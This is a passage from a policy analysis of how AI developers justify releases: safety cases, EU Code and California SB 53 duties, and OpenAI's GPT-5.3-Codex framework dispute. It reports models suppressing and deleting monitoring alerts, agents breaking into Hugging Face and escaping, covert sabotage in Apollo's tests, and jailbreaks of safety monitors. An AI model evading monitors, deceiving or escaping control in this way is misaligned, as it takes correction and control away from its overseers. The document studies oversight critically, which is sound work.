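| Preparing the case | The safeguards in training, containment and monitoring | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Detecting awareness of tests | A threshold that would block the run | Where to set it |
| Internal challenge | A "dissent report" by another team member, and the training team's response | Whether the response is good enough |
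| Approval | The case that senior leaders review | When a leader should use a veto |
| New problems | A plan for pausing the affected runs | Which problems would invalidate the case |
| Serious incidents | Findings and improvements, published after the investigation | Which incidents are serious |

The dissent report would give someone inside the company much the same job that Barrett and colleagues did from outside. That person would have better information and could finish before the run continued, but would work for the company whose plans were at stake. The plan for pausing would address part of the validity problem in Google DeepMind's argument, because OpenAI would have to consider in advance what to do if new evidence undermined its case.

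The vetoes could matter more. The senior reviewers would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could stop a run, whereas under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. But everyone with a veto would be senior company staff. One report says that auditors and internal oversight bodies would get enough access to check the case, but neither report mentions publishing the safety cases. Unless OpenAI publishes them, most outsiders will learn about the reasoning only when something has gone wrong.

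By 18 November, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee, but the word "may" leaves it unclear when such a review is compulsory.

On 30 November, OpenAI extended the idea to the industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. That would make the trigger for a safety case more exact than words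 such as "severe". However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

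## What EU and California law require developers to explain

A developer can choose whether to publish a safety case, but it has less choice under rules that have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California, home to several of the largest AI companies, since January 2026. The EU rules lead companies to justify each release in detail, but mainly to a regulator. California law requires companies to publish a summary of their test results, but does not explicitly require them to explain why those results justified the release.

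### Who signs the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Providers of these models, in practice the most advanced ones, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these four duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter.

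Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but may show in some other way that it meets them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to benefit from less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act. Outsiders need to know whether a developer signed because the detailed duties below come from the Code.

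The compliance deadline also depends on when a model was released. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before 2 August 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came out after it.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company to define tiers for each main risk and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what models can do, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. The company must also justify the tiers, as Buhl and colleagues thought a real safety case should.

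The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk, so a company could place its tiers very high, though it would have to defend that choice to the regulator. "Measurable" also does not necessarily mean a test score.

The company must then apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for the ways an assessment can go wrong, such as weak elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and users getting around safeguards. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so it does not settle how large the margin should be, the question that led Anthropic to drop its own buffer. But the company must still commit to a margin. A stated margin would have shown how close the uplift result for Claude Opus 4 could come to Anthropic's limit.

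Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This applies to development and use as well as release, so it covers internal deployment. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must deal with them before going further. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and it must repeat the assessment. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Measure 4.2 has no exception for a signatory whose rivals are less careful, although a signatory might try to account for rivals' behavior in its criteria for acceptable risk.

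### The reasons for proceeding

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", covers much of what was missing from the earlier cases. The signatory must give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with details of its safety margins. It must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators, governments or other outsiders influenced the decision.

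Google DeepMind's argument about scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not list the events that could undermine it. A Model Report would have to name any such event that the company could reasonably foresee, such as giving the model access to much more powerful tools.

These conditions specify when a past decision no longer holds. A company could list several of them without revealing what test result would have stopped the release. The measurable tiers in the framework should provide that information, if the company explains how its test results correspond to them.

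Measure 7.3 requires the company to report all the results that matter for understanding the risks, how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores where applicable. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The biology reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both full elicitation details and sample questions.

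The company must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when its safeguards are in place. This comparison would help in cases like Gemini 3 Pro, where outsiders could not tell whether the release depended on the safeguards.

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report if there are reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident involving a similar model, has "materially undermined" the justification in it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could therefore oblige a different company to review its own justification. For its most capable models, a company must also send a new version at least every six months, with some exceptions.

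### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.7, the company must provide it by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires.

The AI Office can let a company that is acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim version without delay. This version must include the reasons for proceeding, but the test results can come later. This order is sensible because it makes it harder for a company to release a model first and work out its reasons afterward.

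The AI Office also receives the company's safety framework without redactions. It can ask for evidence of the key decisions and for more detailed records of the tests and safeguards, which the company must keep for at least ten years.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The measure does not list the justification, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, or the account of how the company decided among the summary's required contents.

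Private reporting lets a regulator read details about biological weapons that nobody should publish, and it may make a company more candid about its doubts. But outsiders have to trust that the AI Office reads the reports critically, and they cannot compare the private justification with the public system card. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed how much such a comparison can reveal.

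### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition is narrower than the threat models in many safety frameworks. For example, it apparently excludes a cyberattack in which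 a hacker uses a model as an assistant and supervises every step.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of internal deployment. Another of the ten is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

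The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to fulfil its framework. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years.

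SB 53 also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic.

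### Whether SB 53 requires reasons

The text of SB 53 largely supports the reading that a company must publish results and follow its own rules but need not explain a particular release. None of the items required in the transparency report is a justification, and the part of the framework about deployment describes a general procedure. The legislature required companies to give reasons for changing a framework or redacting a document, but not for releasing a model.

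But a company may still have to give some reasons. A risk assessment normally ends in a judgement, so a fair summary might have to include the argument for that judgement. The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

SB 53's requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks could matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in their frameworks to publish some of their reasoning. If these promises are part of what SB 53 makes binding, California's attorney general could seek a penalty against a company that breaks them.

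This gives a company a reason to promise less. It can avoid the duty by leaving a promise out, or by removing it later and publishing a justification. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

### Anthropic's second framework

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of doing the last of these. In a list of criticisms that Zvi reproduces, Calvin wrote that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its voluntary policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". According to Calvin, this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

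According to Zvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by defending both the compliance framework and the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The argument from flexibility is partly convincing. A company that risks a penalty whenever it breaks a promise will hesitate to promise anything experimental, and with only one document it might drop its more ambitious commitments. But a promise that a company can break without legal consequences gives outsiders less assurance. If the compliance framework is the only one that counts under SB 53, California could not penalise Anthropic just for failing to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could also be obeying the law even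 if Calvin's point about internal deployment is right, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company handles that risk but does not set any limits.

The ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a developer that breaks a promise in that policy has not necessarily made a false statement. Anyone checking a release against the law therefore has to find out which document the company treats as its legal framework. OpenAI also has two frameworks.

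### The seven steps under each set of rules

The table compares both sets of rules with the seven steps from threat model to release. A signatory of the EU Code has to work out everything in the second column and send it to the AI Office.

| Step | EU Code: must exist and reach the AI Office | EU Code: public summary, where necessary | SB 53: must be public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Risk scenarios, and the results of modelling the risk | Not listed | Not listed, though a summary of the assessment may include it |
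| Capability threshold | Measurable tiers, with a justification | A summary of the framework | How the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Evaluation and elicitation | Methods, scoring, elicitation and random samples | Not listed | A summary of the assessment; elicitation not listed |
| Result | All relevant results | High-level description | Summary |
| Determination | Detailed justification, margins, and conditions that would undo it | Not listed | Not listed |
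| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | High-level description | The general approach, and steps taken for this model |
| Release | How the company made the decision, and any outside influence on it | Not listed | The general procedure only |

In the terms used for the earlier cases, all seven steps would be *stated* in a complete Model Report, but only to the regulator. Both sets of rules would allow the reasoning behind the determination and the release decision to stay *missing* for the public.

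In a case like Gemini 3 Pro's simulated cyberattacks, a signatory of the Code should give the AI Office a measurable tier and explain why a model below it is safe enough. Under SB 53, a summary reporting that the model completed none of the attacks would probably be enough.

For a public release, SB 53 does not require the company to send the state anything beyond what it publishes. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They can cover a model the company never releases, whereas a Model Report is due only before a model goes on the market.

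### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the Commission had added 38 people to the AI Office and that it can ask companies for documents and interview their employees. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate a model itself.

The first requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations, and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge,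 confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, but the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

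Legal experts told Euronews they doubted that the Act applied to these incidents. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, while a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. The Code supports the Commission on this point, however, because signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release.

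Mondaq notes that a request for information comes before any formal proceedings. The topics reported so far do not include a company's reasons for releasing a particular model, so the public has not yet seen the Commission enforce Measure 7.2.

### California sues OpenAI under other laws

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a reportable incident under SB 53, the state's new AI safety law (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Companies have to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

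SB 53 also requires companies to report a category of incident that CalMatters leaves out. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which looks closer to this category than the attack on Hugging Face does. Whether it qualifies depends on how deceptive the agents were and how much they increased the risk. The EU Code is stricter about hacking, since signatories normally have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to.

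California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The reported grounds do not include SB 53. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

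The older laws may suit Bonta's purpose better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from conduct he calls risky, while SB 53 provides for a capped penalty. He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. SB 53 has a similar ban on misleading statements, and a ruling on his claim could affect how carefully companies word their safety documents.

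OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes.

Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoena he served in September with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even an investigator with legal powers had to work largely from the public record. A watchdog has separately alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

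### What the law may require next

The California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" before it passed, and other states have followed a similar model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

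The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reached a similar view in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, so that governments can check it and write better rules later. They call the law a critical first step, but think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

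The "verify" half of that approach is still weak for release decisions, because a published summary gives the state little to check. California started to address this in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

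In November, Newsom's advisers recommended going much further. They want the state, rather than companies, to set baseline safety standards, and they want licensed auditors to check models during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the auditors would give regulators unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if a model threatened a catastrophe. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days.

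The advisers also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. State assignment would make auditors less dependent on a company's goodwill, but it would not by itself give the public the auditors' findings or the company's reasons for a release.

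None of these recommendations is binding, and legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December. Congress could also override the state laws. According to Calvin, Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill that would displace significant parts of those laws. Zvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

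## Checking a release against the developer's own promises: GPT-5.3-Codex

The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 depends on one line of its Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. At that level the framework calls for safeguards against users who misuse the model and against the model itself. The Midas Project said OpenAI had left out the safeguards against the model itself.

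A reader can check a claim like this by copying out the determination, listing every safeguard the framework attaches to it (with any conditions), and looking for each safeguard in the system card. If one is missing, the developer's reason has to fit both the framework's wording and the evidence.

### The designation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the designation as precautionary. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but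 not sufficient, so the results did not settle whether the model had reached it.

The card does not give the threshold scores, but a reader can roughly infer one of them. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for High. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. If that test determined the High rating, the threshold was between those two scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The improvement was much larger on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

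### What the framework required and what OpenAI reported

The disputed line requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The table compares all four requirements at the High level with the system card.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reported | Grade |
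|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Types of control, with no test results | Controls stated, whether they meet the standard missing |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, two monitors, action against accounts, identity checks for heavy users of risky functions | Stated |
| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that reviews the model's work afterwards | Adequate safeguards missing, reason stated |
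| Contributions to cyber defence | Wider access for vetted defenders, and a free security tool for some open-source projects | Stated |

The security entry has little detail. It refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI probably reused the text from that product's card.

OpenAI reported much more about misuse, including unflattering results. On a deliberately hard test set, the second monitor caught 78 per cent of dangerous prompts and 89 per cent of dangerous answers. Hired testers, using earlier Codex models, found six universal jailbreaks for this monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' six were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. OpenAI did have safeguards and had tested them, though readers may disagree about whether they were good enough.

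To address misalignment, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months. It conceded that because this monitoring works after the fact, it does not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". A Safeguards Report sets out how OpenAI's safeguards address each route to harm. The company therefore claimed that the requirement did not apply, rather than that it had been met.

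The line concerns internal use, so any breach would have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model on a large scale, possibly before the disputed release on 5 February. OpenAI does not define "large-scale" in the framework, but it did not argue that its use was small. Its developers said they had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment.

### The allegation and OpenAI's answer

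Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the Midas Project's argument that the High designation should have triggered the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating "the associated safeguards", but acknowledged a gap in them much later in the same document. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires a company to choose its own plan and follow it.

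OpenAI answered in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability and that the company was "confident in our compliance".

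### Testing both readings against the text

The layout of OpenAI's framework, which lists risks in one column and "risk-specific" safeguards in the next, gives some support to the company's reading. The two risks in the High cyber row are that attackers could carry out far more attacks and that a model could get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. Only the second comes with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the misalignment safeguards are meant to address that second risk, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

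Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of OpenAI's documents, had already noticed the ambiguity in April 2025, before GPT-5.3-Codex was released. He wrote on AI Lab Watch that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that long-range autonomy might be needed too.

But the safeguards column has its own conditions. The misuse safeguards apply to external deployment, and the misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment. Autonomy is not mentioned in either, although this would have been the obvious place to make it a condition.

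An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that a developer can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence for this claim is long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model cannot act alone as the threat model describes. So a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement would apply only to models that have long-range autonomy, and no developer could ever use this claim. The appendix is only illustrative, but it fits the Midas Project's reading much better.

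Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, called the passage unambiguous and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanations unconvincing. "Unambiguous" is too strong, given Stein-Perlman's footnote, but the critics still have the better reading. On that reading, OpenAI had to make the case in a Safeguards Report, supported by evaluations, that the model was insufficiently autonomous, rather than just declare it.

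### The evidence on long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards would be compulsory if the model had long-range autonomy, so the evidence about that ability matters. OpenAI wrote that it did not "yet have evidence" that the model had it. It also admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for the ability and relied on proxies. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and it gave no score or cut-off for it in the card. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's launch figures put GPT-5.3-Codex at 77.3 per cent on version 2.0 of that test, up from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. The spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed OpenAI's judgement about the model's autonomy.

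Some other results in the card support OpenAI. The model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, the outside security company, that required planning and recovery from errors. It also failed three of OpenAI's own 15 network scenarios. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding. The model must be able to carry out a whole "High" threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction and succeed at social engineering where needed.

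Other results point the opposite way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off too many alerts to finish, so it found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so this is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. But the model did defeat a monitoring system, which is the ability that the framework's second risk is about.

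OpenAI's two positions are also hard to reconcile. A model can reach High by automating cyberattacks end to end against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that could do that would come very close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy, which uses a cyberattack as its example. The difference might be social engineering, which not every attack needs, but OpenAI did not make that argument.

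Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI assumed High ability in hacking because it could not rule it out, it should have done the same for autonomy. This seems right, because the tests for autonomy were worse than those for hacking. An OpenAI researcher had criticised Anthropic's improvised method for clearing Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin thought the criticism applied at least as well to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy.

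Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI another reason for caution. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex acted covertly at a low but not zero rate, and was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when instructed to. The tasks were short and run in a sandbox, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from realistic monitoring. But Apollo noted that the improvement could weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind.

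A company has a strong incentive to decide such questions in its own favour. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Nothing published shows that OpenAI has made unreasonable calls, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

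### Whether a precaution creates the same duties

OpenAI's framework does not mention precautionary designations, and its requirements apply to systems that "reach" or "cross" a threshold. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the requirements did not cover a model it had only failed to rule out as High. Instead, *Cyber Safety*, its page for developers, says that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High under the framework "requires additional safeguards". Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, without mentioning that the designation was precautionary.

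The sensible default is that a precautionary designation carries the same duties as a confirmed finding unless the framework provides otherwise, and OpenAI's framework does not. Applying every duty may make a company slower to take precautions, but the danger from a model does not depend on how much its developer has proved. If a company could choose which safeguards to apply after a precautionary designation, outsiders would also have no fixed list to check the release against.

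Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". It had begun monitoring internal use by then, but it had almost three months after that warning to finish the misalignment safeguards or correct the clause.

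### Whether a system card can settle what a framework means

Outsiders can only hold a company to what it wrote, even though the company knows best what it intended. If it can explain on release day that it meant something narrower, its framework no longer limits the release. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the note where critics would find it, but Calvin complained that it had neither admitted missing its own requirement nor updated the framework beforehand.

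Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation before the company's leaders decide. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification and did not mention this procedure in it. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it at least published a new version of the policy with a changelog, so readers could tell which text was in force. OpenAI could have done the same, or written the Safeguards Report and argued there that the model lacked autonomy.

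More exact wording does not always prevent such disputes. Gallagher describes an xAI framework that barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Because the rule gave a number, anyone could see that the model was over the limit, but xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

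Google's case concerned which model its tests covered. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, then that Google had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later with a separate model card.

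### What followed

No regulator or court has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI broke its framework or SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit concerns the later Hugging Face attack. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

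If a court did take up the question, OpenAI's frankness would count against it, because the case rests largely on the company's own admissions that its monitoring was inadequate and its autonomy tests were not robust. Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, worried that SB 53 would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

When OpenAI published its separate legal framework in May, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anyone making the same allegation about a later model would first have to show that the law makes the promise in question binding.

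The argument about autonomy became harder to rely on in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring of the model's whole course of action. The same month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its models reportedly operated on their own for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity.

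Johnston said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The attack shows how quickly a defence based on a missing ability can stop being valid, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, since the newer models were more capable. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. In February, OpenAI had cited its monitoring of internal Codex use as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment, but that monitoring did not extend to the test in which the escape happened.

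In the February card, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Six months later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, increasing the computing power they need by roughly 20 per cent, The Next Web reported. Unlike the monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, the monitor for GPT-6 Astra can stop a task while the model is still working.

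## Reconstructing decisions to hold a model back or limit its release

Developers released every model discussed so far in some form, including GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards fell short of what OpenAI's framework appeared to require. An outsider can learn little about a developer's release rule from approvals alone. Suppose one developer releases any model that scores below 50 on a dangerous capability test and holds back the rest, while another releases everything it builds. If all their models score below 50, the two developers make the same release decisions.

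Decisions to hold a model back would be the most useful to outsiders trying to work out a developer's cutoff for release, but they tend to be the least documented. If a developer approves a model that scores 40 and holds back one that scores 60, its cutoff must be somewhere in between. Outsiders can infer this only if the developer publishes the score of the model it held back, and companies usually publish test results as part of a release. SB 53 and the EU Code also tie their main reports to a release.

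Companies also choose whether to announce that they have held a model back. A model may stay unreleased because it is late, expensive to run or disappointing, but citing safety makes the company look better.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not make it generally available. Instead, it let partner organisations that maintain important software use the model only for cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a system card, its first for a model it had not made generally available, which makes this decision much easier to study than most decisions to hold a model back.

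In the card, Anthropic said it made the decision largely because of the model's hacking ability. In the company's tests, Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Defenders and attackers can both use that ability, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

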